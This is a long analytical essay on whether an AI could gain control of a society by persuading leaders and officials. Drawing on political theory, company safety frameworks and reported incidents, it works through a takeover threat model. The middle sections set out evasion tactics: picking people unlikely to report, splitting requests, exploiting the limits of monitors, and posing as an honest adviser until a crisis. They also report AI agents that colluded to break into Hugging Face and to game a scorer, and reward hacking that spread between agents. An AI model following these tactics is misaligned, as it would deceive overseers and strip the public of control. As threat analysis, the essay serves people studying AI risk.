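An AI adviser would be harder to remove than Rasputin, since it could have copies elsewhere. Its influence might also be harder to notice. Everyone at court knew that the tsar's family listened to Rasputin, whereas a president can consult an AI in private. But if her decisions started to harm the people around her, they would have a reason to find out why she was making them.

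### Why rulers depend on supporters

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, explains why rulers have to look after those people. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, when 197 barons and the pope chose a new king. The group with a formal say in choosing a leader can be much larger than the group whose support he needs. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

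The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader spends money. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, imagine a leader with $1,000, who can either share it among her supporters or buy something worth $20 to everyone in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, so they would rather have the public benefit. If she needs 50, either choice is worth $20 to each of them.

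The size of the selectorate affects how loyal the supporters are. A challenger may promise a supporter a place in his own coalition, but he can drop her once he has won. In the model, her chance of keeping a place is

chance of a place under the new leader = size of winning coalition / size of selectorate

If the leader needs ten people out of a selectorate of 20, a supporter who defects has a 50% chance of keeping her privileges. If the leader needs ten out of 10,000, the chance is 0.1%, so she will put up with much worse treatment before defecting.

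In a dictatorship with a small coalition and a large selectorate, an AI would therefore have few people to win over, but each would have a lot to lose by turning against the ruler. The AI would do better to win over the ruler, whose supporters would tolerate some strange decisions as long as they kept their privileges. It would have a harder time if its plans required money that had been going to the supporters.

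An AI would have to win over many more people in a democracy, but it could sometimes approach local patrons instead of individual voters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that in many Indian constituencies, a patron can deliver a whole bloc of votes, so politicians have to satisfy the patrons rather than the voters.

The theory treats supporters as people who compare offers, and leaves out much of what might make them obey or rebel, such as fear or religious belief. It also assumes that a challenger can't make a binding promise. An AI that both sides trusted might be able to guarantee such promises, which would make defection safer and rulers easier to overthrow.

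### If AI does the work of soldiers and officials

People who don't choose the leader can also stop a takeover by refusing to do their jobs. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike across the country, and Kapp gave up after four days.

AI companies depend on their staff in the same way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't run the company without its engineers.

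Such threats weaken as AI does more of the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic still needs people to decide what to build and to check the results, but a walkout by programmers would do less damage than it once would have. If AI could also run an army's drones and a ministry's paperwork, a coup leader like Kapp could stay in office without the civil servants' cooperation.

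This makes a coup easier for people as well as for AI. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to obey him, then sell them to the army. An AI that had won over that person, or had tampered with the training, could use the models' hidden loyalty for its own ends.

A leader who replaces his soldiers with AI becomes as dependent on the AI as he was on them. If it reliably follows his orders, the result is a human dictatorship. If it doesn't, he has already got rid of the people who could have stopped it. The AI could then get its way by threatening to stop work, and would have little need to persuade him.

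Ordinary citizens could lose influence too. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that a government's sources of revenue partly determine whether rulers facing a possible revolution repress people or appease them. A government that relies on taxes from people's work loses income when they strike or leave. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to keep citizens satisfied.

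### Handing over decisions willingly

Leaders may also give an AI power because its advice is good. Suppose a finance minister asks an AI to draft a budget, finds the draft better than her officials' version, and signs it. The next year she reads only the summary. After ten years she still has the legal authority to reject the AI's budget, but most of the officials who knew how to write one have left, so rejecting it would leave her with no budget.

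Caplan's doubts about the power of words don't apply here, because the minister gets what she asked for each time. Her mistake was to let the alternative to delegating disappear. Delegation doesn't have to go that far. Many governments let central banks set interest rates, but laws define the task and parliament can take it back.

In November 2026, AI companies began publicly disputing whether people should ever hand such authority to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical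 cases" over to AI, but that in many other cases they would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of this view make an analogy to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They think the same reasoning applies once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone else.

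Leaders at rival companies did not name Anthropic but objected to the general idea of handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for such tasks, he thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses, including using AI to develop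 more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic pointed out that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

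Castro observes that Altman's position and Amodei's stated one are closer than the argument suggests, since both want people to keep control. Some people who expect a handover don't welcome it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not a belief that it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who didn't want a superintelligent AI to rule humanity but saw no other outcome once one existed, and preferred that to everyone dying.

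The dispute is evidence that some people who build AI expect to give it authority, but not that any AI persuaded them to. If they are already willing, an AI would have less persuading to do. People who think a handover is inevitable may also put less effort into preventing it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a car or a cancer drug but much harder to apply inside a government. Drafting a budget, summarising intelligence reports and choosing which candidates for judge the president will see are all tasks, but an AI that did all of them would be doing much of the work of governing, even if a person signed every document. How much control people kept would depend on whether they could still reject the AI's work and do the job without it.

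## Does the spread of power across society prevent such control?

The spread of power across society would make control by persuasion slow and hard to hide, but wouldn't reliably prevent it. A finance minister who can no longer reject her AI's budget still can't command the courts, the banks or neighboring countries. An AI that wanted to direct all of them would have to win over many people with conflicting interests, any of whom might expose it. How much protection this gives depends on whether people notice what is happening and whether anyone acts on their warnings.

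### The case that nobody can capture a whole society

Suppose an AI has the complete loyalty of the head of an AI company, and wants a data centre that only the AI controls. The project needs land from a local council, electricity from a utility, chips from a manufacturer and a loan from a bank. The head of the company can't give orders to any of them. A competitor would be glad to tell a regulator that the project looked strange. Even if the AI won over an entire government, other governments would see a rival growing stronger and try to find out why.

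People in these organisations also talk to each other. The banker may call the utility to ask whether the project is real, and auditors, detectives and reporters compare people's stories as part of their jobs. In the voting model, the AI's private messages stopped working once people compared them.

A friend quoted in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* compares power to an efficient market, where other traders have already taken any easy profits. If there were an easy way to gain control of a society through persuasion, someone should have found it in thousands of years of trying, and others should have learned to block it.

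Success also makes the same trick harder to repeat. Once a bank loses money to a fake voice on the telephone, other banks start calling their customers back to confirm requests.

Finally, the AI's opponents can use persuasive AIs too. If someone heard an AI on one side and an elite debater on the other, and the debater's effect simply subtracted from the AI's, the AI would keep only its 4.6-point lead from the debate experiments. It would have almost no advantage over a rival AI of nearly equal ability.

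Together, these arguments are strong if an AI needs many organisations to cooperate, but weaker if any one organisation would be enough. An AI that needs approval from all of ten agencies faces ten obstacles, but an AI looking for a government to host it can try nearly 200. Divided societies also contain people who want help against their rivals, as Cortés found in Mexico.

### How many people could an AI approach in secret?

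Suppose each person the AI approaches has a 1% chance of raising an effective alarm, meaning one that stops the AI. If people decide independently,

chance of staying hidden = 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people approached. After 100 approaches the chance is 37%, and after 1,000 it is 0.004%. Exposure becomes more likely than not at the 69th approach. The table gives the AI's chance of staying hidden for other rates of alarm.

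| Chance that each person raises an effective alarm | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

A more persuasive AI can stay hidden more easily because it has to approach fewer people. Suppose it needs 20 helpers and each approach has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. If 5% of people agree to help, it has to approach about 400, and its chance of staying hidden is about 2%. If 15% agree, it has to approach about 133, and its chance of staying hidden rises to 26%. If half agree, it has to approach about 40, and the chance rises to 67%.

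The helpers then have to keep quiet. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance of exposing the AI in any month, there is only a 9% chance that all stay silent for a year. On these assumptions, a large conspiracy is very hard to hide for years, but a brief one with a handful of people is not.

### When the alarm doesn't work

The AI could lower the risk by choosing people who are unlikely to report it. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year may know whether he resents his employer or has kept secrets before. If choosing carefully cut the risk per person from 1% to 0.1%, the AI could approach 1,000 people with the same 37% chance of staying hidden. This doesn't help if the AI needs one particular official, who may be likely to report it.

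The AI could also ask for things that don't seem worth reporting. One person might book a van, another collect a parcel and a third lend an access card to a visiting technician. Each request would come with a plausible reason, and none of the three would see the plan. This doesn't work for every task, since someone may eventually have to do something that looks wrong. An investigator who saw all the requests together might also recognise a pattern that no single helper could.

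An AI's developer can record everything it writes, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with human plotters. A monitoring program could search those records for strange requests. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms daily. And if an AI escaped to computers outside its developer's control, the developer would have no record of what it wrote there.

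People may also raise alarms that nobody believes. If 10% of the people approached complain and one complaint in ten leads to action, then 1% of approaches lead to action, as in the example. If investigators act on only one complaint in 100, the rate falls to 0.1%. They may have good reasons for doubt, since some chatbot users wrongly believe that an AI is conscious or that enemies are watching them. An engineer who reported that an AI was secretly recruiting her colleagues might sound like one of these users. She would be much easier to believe if a stranger in another city had reported the same request.

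The assumption that people decide independently matters most. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can detect the AI's method, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each person a 10% chance of exposing it. Each person still has a 1% chance of exposing the method on average. But a method that fools one person would probably fool them all, so the chance of staying hidden after 1,000 approaches is about 90%, instead of the 0.004% it would be if people decided independently.

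Dependence can also hurt the AI. Once one convincing report becomes public, people who had thought nothing of a request may reread their messages and come forward. So the arithmetic is good evidence that an AI can't safely approach thousands of people with a crude offer that any of them might recognise, but much weaker evidence that a method nobody has seen before would fail.

### How companies have treated manipulation

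If society pushes back against dangerous persuasion, we should see some sign of it in what AI companies and lawmakers have done. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked. A model would reach the highest level, "critical", if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

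In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society as a whole.

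In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A takeover would certainly be severe, but takeover by persuasion doesn't fit OpenAI's criteria well. One persuasive conversation does little measurable damage, and influence that builds up over years isn't immediate, though it might be impossible to undo by the time anyone noticed. OpenAI did keep part of the danger on a secondary list of capabilities for further research, which includes the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, tricking people when necessary.

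Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new framework while others criticised the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly requires a response from society but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". The blogger also consulted OpenAI's model o3, whose response described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

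OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but mainly because of hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives two causes: OpenAI had concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the version that omits persuasion.

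In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

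Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as exploratory in March 2026. The company tests how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and how often it tries manipulative tactics. It kept the threshold in version 3.1 of the framework, released on 17 April 2026. The online review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new version an improvement overall, but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

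The harmful manipulation threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only part of the takeover scenario. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use a model for bad ends. A separate part deals with models that pursue their own aims, but its thresholds concern stealth, awareness of their situation and the ability to do AI research. Neither part has a threshold for an AI that manipulates people for its own purposes.

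### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

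These fines give companies a strong reason to prevent manipulation, but they can't directly deter an AI that acts against its developer's wishes. The ban also permits much of what such an AI might do. An assistant that steadily gave good advice and chose which true facts to mention might never use a technique that a court would call manipulative. A regulator would have to learn of the manipulation before it could fine anyone.

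The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the takeover scenario. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signatories that make the most capable models have to assess four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the underlying requirements from August 2026.

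The EU code led OpenAI to put persuasion back on its official list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI describes three levels of dangerous capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring a model for manipulation after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

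Monitoring makes sense against influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI mainly has in mind, but it would come too late if a model won over the company's own staff before release. OpenAI counts extortion by an AI acting on its own as a loss of control, which would include the blackmailed official in the opening scenario. It is less clear whether the engineer who lifts a security restriction because an AI gave her a plausible reason would count.

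Lawmakers and companies have therefore reacted to manipulation before it caused any known catastrophe, which supports the sceptics. But their reaction has been uneven, and the rules are vague where the danger is hardest to measure. OpenAI responded much more concretely to hacking, pausing training for about two weeks and requiring costly monitoring for its most capable models. A break-in is a specific event with an identifiable victim, but if a thousand people each trust an AI slightly too much, there may never be an event that forces anyone to act.

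### Is resilience the neglected defence?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for relying less on the good behaviour of AI models and more on society's ability to withstand harm. They call this resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making some of them safe, or keeping others out of the wrong hands, won't be enough.

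This builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. In the newer essay, they and their co-authors say that the pace of change in people and organisations will limit how fast society changes more than progress in AI will. They regard institutions as an important source of stability but say that institutions also need serious reform.

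Ordinary measures could build resilience against persuasion. A company could require two people to approve a change, call a known number to confirm a request before sending money, and protect employees who report a mistake. These measures work whether the request comes from an AI or a human fraudster, and they don't require anyone to identify the dangerous model first.

Small improvements in reporting could make a large difference. If they raised each person's chance of sounding an effective alarm from 1% to 3%, an AI's chance of staying hidden after approaching 100 people would fall from 37% to about 5%. Some of that improvement could come just from staff knowing whom to call.

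Resilience may be less neglected than it was. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for making society more resilient to AI. But that money still has to be turned into working defences, and "resilience" can cover anything from computer security to help for people who lose their jobs. Very little of the money might go towards protecting an engineer from a persuasive AI.

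Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some delays, such as slow drug testing, so that people benefit from AI sooner. This is in tension with their argument, because safeguards such as a second signature are delays too. Organisations that reform themselves for speed will have to work out which delays waste time and which are there to catch mistakes, and an AI adviser may have its own preference about which to remove.

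People who expect superintelligence will reply that it could overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues rightly criticise this view for assuming an all-powerful AI and then ignoring the organisations and rules in its way. But the AI in this scenario doesn't have to overcome every obstacle by force, because it can ask the people who run those organisations and enforce those rules to make exceptions.

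### Rival and defensive AIs

Persuasive AIs on opposite sides would protect people best if they were about equally persuasive. In their paper on the debater experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. A campaign with a better case could easily lose if it had no comparable AI.

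One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* hopes for a more equal world in which AI makes everyone persuasive, so many more people compete for power and each ends up with less of it. Another replies that a small group that owns the expensive machines could use them to concentrate power instead. Some sceptics about AI propaganda expect governments and large companies to have better AI than their challengers. That would make them harder for an outsider to overthrow, but it would strengthen an AI that had already won over people at the top.

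McKenna worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss public questions. This could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than a person, because these actors could use it to produce arguments in enormous quantities. Even if every argument were sound, the public would hear mostly those that suited these actors.

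Rivals also can't answer arguments they don't know about. In a public campaign, each side can hear what the other says. If an AI privately tells an official that an inquiry would endanger national security, a rival AI can reply only if the official consults it or someone tells it about the conversation.

If he does ask for a second opinion, he may get a useful one from a different company's product, or he may open another window and consult the same model. Many institutions could make this mistake without realising it. If a regulator, a bank and a newspaper each use a separate check that misses 10% of manipulative requests, and the misses are independent, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same model, one in ten could get past them.

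A shared blind spot would be enough for this to happen, even if copies of the model didn't cooperate. Using models from different companies would help, but companies often train on similar data with similar methods, so their models may share some blind spots too.

A defensive AI must itself be trustworthy, because it has the same opportunities as the AI it guards against. Someone who asks a "guardian" whether to believe each message gives it great influence over what they believe. OpenAI lists a model "colluding with oversight models" among the dangers it studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with harmful aims could persuade the people who audit it.

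Some defences are computer programs, which would be much harder for an AI to persuade than an auditor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required programs that check a model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word or part of a word. Constantin reports that these programs are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and use about 20% more computing power. An AI might still find other ways to avoid detection.

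But a friendly conversation with an employee may show none of the signs of a break-in. Thirty minutes can also be enough time to persuade someone, since the debate experiments changed people's minds in a median of 14 minutes. And a person still has to decide what to do about the alert. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

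### Whether the checks hold in a crisis

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that something like an efficient market for power has existed, but argues that it has failed against political geniuses in troubled times. In a crisis, a few people make decisions quickly, often in secret, and have less time to compare what they know. A request that would normally seem outrageous may then seem like common sense.

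Germany's checks on power failed within two months of Hitler's appointment as chancellor. On 23 March 1933 parliament passed a law that let his government legislate without it. By then the police had arrested many Communist members, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. South Korea's parliament, by contrast, resisted when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Within about three hours, 190 members got into their building and voted unanimously against it, and he lifted it before dawn.

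A crisis doesn't always defeat the checks, so an AI couldn't count on one to do so. It could wait for a better opportunity, but waiting is risky if it already has helpers. If twenty people each had a 1% chance of exposing it every month, at least one would almost certainly do so within five years. An AI would do better to recruit nobody and spend those years as a useful, honest adviser. There would be no plot for anyone to discover, and when a crisis came, officials would already be asking it what to do.

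## Could one mind hold together and know enough to direct a society?

An AI would find it very hard to know enough to run a society well, but it would need much less knowledge to rule one badly or to stop people from interfering with it. It would also have to act as a single mind, but if a whole government consulted it in a crisis, thousands of copies would be answering separate questions, and they might not all be working towards the same goal.

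### What copies of a model have in common

If a finance minister and a general ask the same chatbot for advice at the same time, two copies of it answer. Both run on the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so they tend to reason and judge alike. But unless someone connects them, neither copy has access to the other's conversation. Their tasks also conflict, because the minister's copy is looking for cuts in the defence budget and the general's copy is looking for arguments against them.

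Whether copies of an AI would work together depends on whether their aim concerns the world at large or only their own conversations. If training made every copy want AI to control the government, they would share a goal without ever having been in contact. If training made every copy eager to please its user, that same trait would lead two copies to oppose each other when their users wanted opposing things.

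Copies that share a goal but can't communicate would still struggle to divide up the work. In the voting example, private messages to council members worked better than a public report only if the AI coordinated them. The copies could try to coordinate by using something they all know, such as the date, to decide which member gets honest advice. But every copy would have to think of the same rule and expect the others to follow it.

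A secret goal would also have to be almost perfectly uniform across copies of the model. If the model had 100 million conversations a day and one copy in a million told its user about the plan, 100 people would hear about it every day.

### One agency or many competitors?

Bostrom's singleton can contain many agents with different goals, as a democratic state does, but it must prevent threats to itself and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. He would also count separate cultures as one agency if they all came to hold the same values. A million copies of a model might therefore qualify without any central command if they shared the same goals for the world.

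Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. The trend is weak evidence, because the number of independent states has risen since 1945 as empires broke up. He also thinks better surveillance could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make central control harder.

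In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress in AI would come from many teams that buy and copy each other's improvements, so no single system would get far ahead. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of copied human minds, in which copies of the same person trust each other and form clans, but the clans compete. So Hanson accepts that copies might cooperate closely, but doubts that one group of them would end up in charge of everything.

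Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent with goals of its own. In a 2019 report he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task and then stopping. He thought developers could prevent such systems from colluding by making them different from one another and limiting their contact.

So far, the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture than a singleton, because several companies sell models of similar ability. But companies now give thousands of limited tasks to copies of the same model, which removes some of the variety that Drexler counted on. In July 2026, AI agents also worked together even though they had limited tasks and were kept separate.

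### What happened when agents found each other

That month, OpenAI ran the security test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves.

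One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited helpers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Agents that coordinate this way are much closer to acting as one mind than two chatbots that happen to give similar advice.

But the common aim came from the test, in which OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Those agents therefore shared an interest in fooling the program they expected to score them. The agents also seemed generally inclined to help their "peers". Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and during the week METR studied, they didn't find the general method of cheating they were looking for. Activity on the message board fell after many of their runs ended.

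Copies of one unreleased model produced most of the activity, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it. Agents therefore don't need identical weights to cooperate when they face the same obstacle.

OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. So cooperation recurred over months, but METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier episodes, and we can't tell from it whether the agents had the same aim each time. A new group of agents might cooperate just as readily to get past a new obstacle without having any goal that lasts beyond it.

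### How cheating spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested more directly how one agent's behaviour affects another's. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only a forbidden cheat could pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. All the agents were copies of the same model with the same rule against cheating, so identical weights produced very different behaviour depending on what the agents saw.

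Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%, so copies can also restrain each other.

The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents worked on two problems in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

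The agents also had no common goal. Each was trying to finish its own problem, and learned from its neighbours how to cheat and perhaps that cheating was allowed. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so agents might behave differently if the cheat involved deceiving a person.

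Copies could keep a common goal for years only if it were stored in their weights or in a memory they all used. A goal in the weights would reach every copy automatically. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat could cause lasting misbehaviour if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models.

### The facts a planner doesn't have

Even a perfectly united AI would face an objection that economists first raised against socialist planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner has the facts needed to calculate a plan, because those facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of what separate people know. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities won't last. Such facts change constantly, and statistics omit them by lumping together things that differ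 in place or quality.

People know some things they can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why.

Hayek's alternative was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin, so the economy adjusts without anybody understanding all of it.

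In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott collected cases of planners who ignored such local knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and manage. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second produced up to 30% less wood, and the damage took about a century to become obvious. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often away from land they knew how to farm. Harvests fell, though drought contributed.

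Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often central schemes fail. The campaign that eradicated smallpox was centrally directed, but it relied on local health workers to find each outbreak, which fits Hayek's argument.

### Could AI collect what people know?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In 1967 he returned to the question and wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second, and that the market was starting to look like an outdated calculating device.

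Lange had a good point about calculation. Suppose an economy has 10 million products and a planner describes it with 10 million linear equations. Solving them takes at most about a billion trillion arithmetic steps. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. But the computer can't supply the numbers that go into the equations, which was Hayek's objection.

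The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) address that objection in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn unspoken local knowledge into data, for example by learning from recordings of experts at work, and can process far more of that data at once than any manager could.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers. It asks who should own assets such as a café's ovens, since owners have more reason to invest effort. If only the local manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should own the ovens too, which is Hayek's conclusion in miniature. If AI lets headquarters hold the knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more when

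λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of cafés, and *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can track at once. A manager working alone would get a share α of what her effort is worth when she works with headquarters. Coordination with the other cafés multiplies the value of her effort by λ. The table gives the result for 100 identical cafés when α is 20%.

| Cafés that headquarters can keep track of | How much coordination must multiply the value of effort |
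|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 times |
| 50 | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 1.2 times |

A headquarters that can follow only ten cafés should leave most decisions to the cafés unless coordination is enormously valuable, but if it can follow all 100, it should take over even if coordination adds only a little more than 20%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples that long predate modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

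But these companies planned inside a market. Walmart could see what competitors charged and what suppliers would accept, and bad plans would have lost it money. An AI that directed the whole economy would have no outside prices to learn from and no competitor to expose its mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI still struggles with rare situations that leave little data, though they expect this weakness to shrink.

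Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the same technology could decentralize decisions. People at headquarters have unspoken knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a local restaurant owner that knowledge, she may not need headquarters. He also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

The kind of influence that matters in the takeover scenario doesn't require ownership, so both sides could be right about ownership and still miss it. A million independent restaurant owners might all ask the same AI what to charge and whom to hire. One model would then influence all their decisions, even though they owned their restaurants and no headquarters could give them orders.

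Such an AI would also be unusually well placed to collect local facts. Hayek allowed that decision-makers could use a person's knowledge with that person's "active coöperation". A shipper who asks a chatbot how to fill a half-empty steamer, for example, tells it about the unused space. No planning board ever had hundreds of millions of people volunteering such details.

People might be less frank once they learned how the AI used their answers. Soviet factory managers hid how much they could produce because a good year brought them a higher target. A restaurant owner who suspected an AI was using her figures to set her rent would have a similar reason to lie.

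### How far ahead could it see?

Even complete knowledge of the present would leave the future uncertain. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting a complicated world far ahead. They also expect people to use AI tools that are good at short tasks, which would reduce the advantage of an AI with long-range plans.

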